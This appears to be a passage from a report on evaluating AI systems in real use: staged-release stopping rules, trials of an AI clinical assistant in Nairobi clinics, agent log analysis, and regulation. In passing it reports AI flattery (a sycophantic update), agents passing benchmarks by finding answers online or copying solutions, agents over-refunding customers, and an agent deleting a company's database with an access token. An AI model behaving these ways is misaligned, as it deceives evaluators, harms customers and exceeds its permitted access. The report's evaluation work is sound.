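In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases but the people making decisions don't see its output. This tests the system on incomplete records and slow connections, and its advice can't distort the results by changing what staff do. Testers should decide beforehand what to do if the hidden output points to a patient in immediate danger. The method suits a warning system better than a chatbot, because a chatbot's reply affects what the user writes next.

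### Stopping rules for a staged release

A staged release protects people only if somebody checks the results at each stage and is prepared to stop the release. Suppose a company will accept one serious error per 1,000 conversations. It opens the product to a small group, has reviewers judge 3,000 conversations, and stops if they find seven or more serious errors.

| True rate of serious errors | Expected number in 3,000 | Chance that the rule stops the release |
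|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 3% |
| 2 in 1,000 | 6 | 39% |
| 4 in 1,000 | 12 | 95% |

This rule would rarely stop an acceptable product and would nearly always stop one with four times the acceptable error rate. It would miss a product with twice the acceptable rate more than half the time, so a company worried about a doubling would need a larger sample. Reviewing 3,000 conversations at two minutes each takes 100 hours.

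The company should set the rule in advance because it will be under pressure to explain away bad results later. OpenAI had no such rule when it released its sycophantic update in April 2025. Even a strict rule would have failed if the reviewers had not counted flattery as an error.

### Trials and monitoring

A staged release can double as a randomized trial if the company randomly chooses who gets the product first. Measuring outcomes can take much longer than the release itself, as in the MASAI trial of breast screening, and even a large trial can miss very rare harms.

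Monitoring continues after the trial ends, but incident counts are hard to interpret on their own. Lin and colleagues note that US federal crash reports on automated cars include unverified information, omit how many miles the cars drove, and may describe the same crash several times. A product with more users will also produce more complaints even if it is safer. Companies should review a random sample of ordinary cases as well as the reported failures. The sample gives an error rate, and the reports can reveal failures too rare to appear in the sample.

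### An AI assistant in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health, a company that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, used most of these practices. Its patients mainly see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a one-year supervised internship. In February 2024 Penda introduced AI Consult, which used an LLM to comment on a clinician's notes and plans. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda and OpenAI developed and tested a second version.

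In the first version, clinicians had to click a button to get advice. They used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct suggestions. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 random cases and found no harmful advice in the 99 it could assess. By the rule of three, a harm rate of up to 3% was still plausible.

The second version, built on GPT-4o, runs automatically each time a clinician finishes part of the patient's record. It shows green if it finds no problem and yellow if it finds a moderate concern. A red result opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge but can overrule.

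Penda had considered running the check only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. In testing, clinicians had often explained the plan by then and found it awkward to take back. Early versions also gave too many red alerts about missing medical history, so Penda relaxed the threshold. It added the green mark because, without one, clinicians kept waiting in case a warning appeared.

When many clinics used the tool at once, its replies became too slow to be useful. Penda's staff discovered this only after release, by sitting with clinicians as they worked. Engineers then cut the average response time to under three seconds.

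### Getting clinicians to act on the alerts

From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. The reported total is 39,849 visits, although the two groups add up to 39,579. The software ran silently for clinicians without access, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received.

At first, the alerts made little difference. About 35 to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, both among clinicians who could see the alerts and among those who couldn't. Penda then had respected clinicians coach their colleagues, and it told clinicians how their rates compared with everyone else's. It also asked them to write their notes during the visit, because advice that arrived after the patient had collected the medicine was useless. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among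 clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40% among those who couldn't.

Clinicians who know that their managers are watching this measure may write whatever clears the alert. For a better measure, 108 physicians reviewed the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI.

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction in the main period |
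|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% | 32% |
| Ordering tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% (not significant) | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% (not significant) | 13% |

Korom and colleagues take the larger reductions in the main period as evidence that the coaching worked. That is likely, but Penda had also made the software faster, and the margins of error for the two periods overlap.

The published figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%. These rates are high partly because the reviewing physicians judged strictly, and two physicians reviewing the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. The physicians saw only the written record, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians, though random assignment and blind review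 limit how much this could have affected the result.

The researchers also had GPT-4.1 grade the visits, and its grades showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors. This is higher than the physicians' figure, possibly because GPT-4.1 rates care higher when it follows advice from a similar model. A company that relied only on AI graders would have reported a much larger benefit than the physicians found.

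### Fewer errors, but no proven gain for patients

Four days after that study ended, another trial of AI Consult began enrolling patients at Penda's clinics. The Gates Foundation funded it, and OpenAI provided computing credits but had no role in the design or analysis. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports on 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, randomly assigned to work with or without the tool. NIHR Birmingham BRC announced the results on June 26, 2026, in *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

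The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjusted result probably favored AI, unlike the raw rates, because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic, for example, had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group.

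The trial did not establish that AI Consult made patients better off, but it could easily have missed a modest benefit. It was designed to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, a large effect to expect from software that only gives advice. With the same allowance for similarities among each clinician's patients, a trial would need roughly 52,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.6%. According to Agweyu and colleagues, detecting modest differences in deaths or hospital admissions would take more than 100,000.

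AI Consult did improve the written records. In a review of 2,000 visits, clinicians with access to the tool were more likely to have recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. Six Kenyan family physicians examined 1,000 of its red alerts and judged 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Penda's earlier audit found no harmful advice, but it covered all kinds of advice from an older version, and Penda's own staff rated the advice.

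Clinicians' response to the advice was a bigger problem than the advice itself. They followed it fully in 195 of the 1,000 cases and partly in 573, and the physicians considered the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it justified in only 284. Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool, so it may have measured a less effective version of the program.

Michigan Public (2026) describes a case in which the tool probably made a big difference. A clinical officer heard an unusual sound in an infant's heart and, after an alert from the tool, referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The officer said she would otherwise have sent the child home. Cases like this, and cases in which bad advice causes serious harm, are too rare for a trial of 9,691 patients to measure.

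The trial also had an independent safety board, which reviewed the results after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend changing or stopping the trial. A company could give a similar board authority over each stage of a release.

### Measuring what people can do

Mondal and Bhardwaj want evaluations of generative AI to measure its effect on people. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, examined 28 cases of deployment and identified three recurring faults:

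- **Proxy displacement** means treating an easy measure as if it were the quality that matters. Code can pass its tests and still have security holes.
- **Temporal collapse** means mistaking performance at one moment for a lasting ability. A student may finish an essay with ChatGPT and learn little.
- **Distributional concealment** means that a good average hides poor results for some groups or places.

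They define a system's usefulness as the change in what a person can do:

*U* = *C*(after) − *C*(before).

Here *C* is a set of measures, such as the quality of decisions or how much somebody remembers. The result depends on what "before" and "after" mean. Suppose a junior programmer completes 10 tasks a week before using an AI assistant, 14 with it, and only 8 without it a year later. The assistant adds four tasks a week at first, but after a year the number the programmer completes without it has fallen by two. A company would need a control group to know whether the assistant caused the decline, since programmers' skills also change for other reasons.

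Proxy displacement is a new name for a problem of construct validity. The 28 cases can't show how common any of the faults are, and some, such as the COMPAS risk score used in criminal courts, don't involve generative AI. The proposal's main contribution is identifying temporal collapse, which few of the tests described so far could have detected. Mondal and Bhardwaj illustrate their full method with an imaginary company, so its cost and reliability in practice are unknown.

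### Evaluation cards

A published score often omits details needed to interpret it. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, present a standard record of who ran a test, with which settings, and on which part of a benchmark. For example, they trace a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH" to one section of a 500-problem version of that benchmark.

The researchers applied the format to about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test was missing. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organizations had reported comparable results, the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time.

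Cards take fairly little work to produce because software can fill in much of the information from existing sources. They would help a buyer notice when a company is the only source for its own score. But even a complete card for a test on perfect photographs would give the buyer little information about how the product performs on blurred ones.

### Reading what an agent did

An AI agent's log records its instructions, each action it took, and the final result. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that testers should read logs because a pass or fail score doesn't show how the agent got there.

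Some agents passed by finding the answers online or copying a solution from a project's history. Others failed because a tool was broken or the grading was too strict. Evaluators can also use logs to tell whether an agent failed because of a typo or because it deleted a branch of the code, although both failures get the same score.

Kirgis and colleagues tested their approach on a benchmark in which agents handle customer service for an airline. Errors and ambiguities in the tasks had made the benchmark understate by nearly 50% how consistently leading agents could succeed in five attempts at the same task. The researchers also found failures in the logs that would probably be catastrophic with real customers. In other tests, agents had refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount.

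Reading logs costs much less than running more tests, but somebody has to decide what to look for. Testers searching for rare, dangerous actions should accept some false alarms, which they can check by hand. Logs from real use can contain private information, so outside researchers may never see the ones that matter most.

### When the model changes before the trial ends

One objection to long trials is that companies replace models faster than researchers can test them. The Nairobi patient trial took 14 months from the first patient to publication, and by then OpenAI had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Agweyu and colleagues accept that their results describe one version at one time.

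A partial answer is to run the long trial on the workflow and repeat shorter tests for each new model. The trial can establish whether automatic checks and coaching help clinicians. Penda designed AI Consult so that its model could be replaced. Before each change, Penda could run the new model on saved cases, then on live ones without showing clinicians the output, and have physicians review a sample. If the new model produced twice as many red alerts, the old trial would be a poor guide, because clinicians might start ignoring the alerts.

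This approach works only if results on the short tests predict what happens to patients. The Nairobi evidence doesn't yet show that they do, since written records improved without a proven improvement in health. A stronger approach would be to keep a randomly chosen group of clinicians on the old version for a few weeks after each update and compare their patients' outcomes with those of the other clinicians' patients. One update would rarely produce enough data, but results from many updates could be combined.

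### Who pays for testing?

Most clinics and many software companies cannot afford a trial with more than 100,000 patients, and Agweyu and colleagues decided not to extend theirs to that size.

Much of the useful evidence is far cheaper. In the Nairobi trial, the model itself cost $0.04 per patient, and spending on antibiotics was about $0.15 per patient lower with AI. The $0.04 excludes software development, training and the research staff who phoned patients. Penda's error study, however, relied mostly on records that its clinics already kept. Hospitals using the same product could also share the cost of one good evaluation instead of each repeating it.

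Skipping a test can also waste staff time. Nurses lost time to false alarms at hospitals that turned on Epic's sepsis model without checking it.

### What delay costs

Delay can also do harm. If the estimates by Korom and colleagues are right, using AI Consult throughout Penda would prevent treatment errors in about 29,000 visits a year. Waiting a year for an outcome trial would allow those errors to happen, although nobody knows how many of them would make a patient sicker.

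The better the evidence that a product works, the stronger this objection is. It also applies less to a staged release than to a complete ban on early use. A company that can't train everyone at once has to make some people wait, and choosing them at random adds no delay. Penda gave the tool to half its clinicians while it collected evidence from both halves.

A company that relies on iterative deployment will also learn much more from early use if it has a control group, a written claim and somebody reviewing the cases.

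### Who can require evidence?

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act when a company makes claims it hasn't tested. The FTC alleged that DoNotPay, a subscription service advertised as "the world's first robot lawyer", had never tested whether its chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's. Under an order that the FTC finalized in February 2025, DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers. The order also bars the company from claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

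The FTC's approach can cover how a product performs in real use, but only where the company has made promises about it. A specific promise such as DoNotPay's needs evidence about the actual service, and a benchmark score might not be enough. A company that makes only vague promises has much less to prove. The FTC also usually acts after people have paid for the product.

The European Union's AI Act goes further for systems it classifies as high-risk, which include many used in hiring. As Mukundan and colleagues summarize it, the Act requires risk management, testing, suitable data, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Providers must also keep a system and a plan for monitoring how their products perform after sale. According to the law firm Steptoe, this requirement survived the 2026 changes to the Act.

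The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules now apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate. Most of the technical standards that companies would use to comply are still missing. Many general chatbots, search summaries and coding agents will probably fall outside the high-risk rules, even when people rely on them for serious decisions.

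Some medical tools have no regulator either. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its authority, so the evidence from Nairobi exists mainly because Penda and its research partners chose to collect it.

The newest commitments in the United States are voluntary. On December 3, 2026, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would each hire an external auditor by December 31 to monitor "model safety". According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the companies will also set up internal controls to keep models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways". They agreed to have minimum standards for these controls by January 31, 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline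 for finishing their work.

These audits could measure how agents perform in use if the auditors read logs from real customers' agents. They might then uncover risks like the access token that let an agent delete PocketOS's database. The announced commitments don't require auditors to measure wrong medical advice, invented sentences in patients' records or flattery. They also cover only six companies, so firms such as Nabla and Epic that build products for hospitals would still decide for themselves how much to test.
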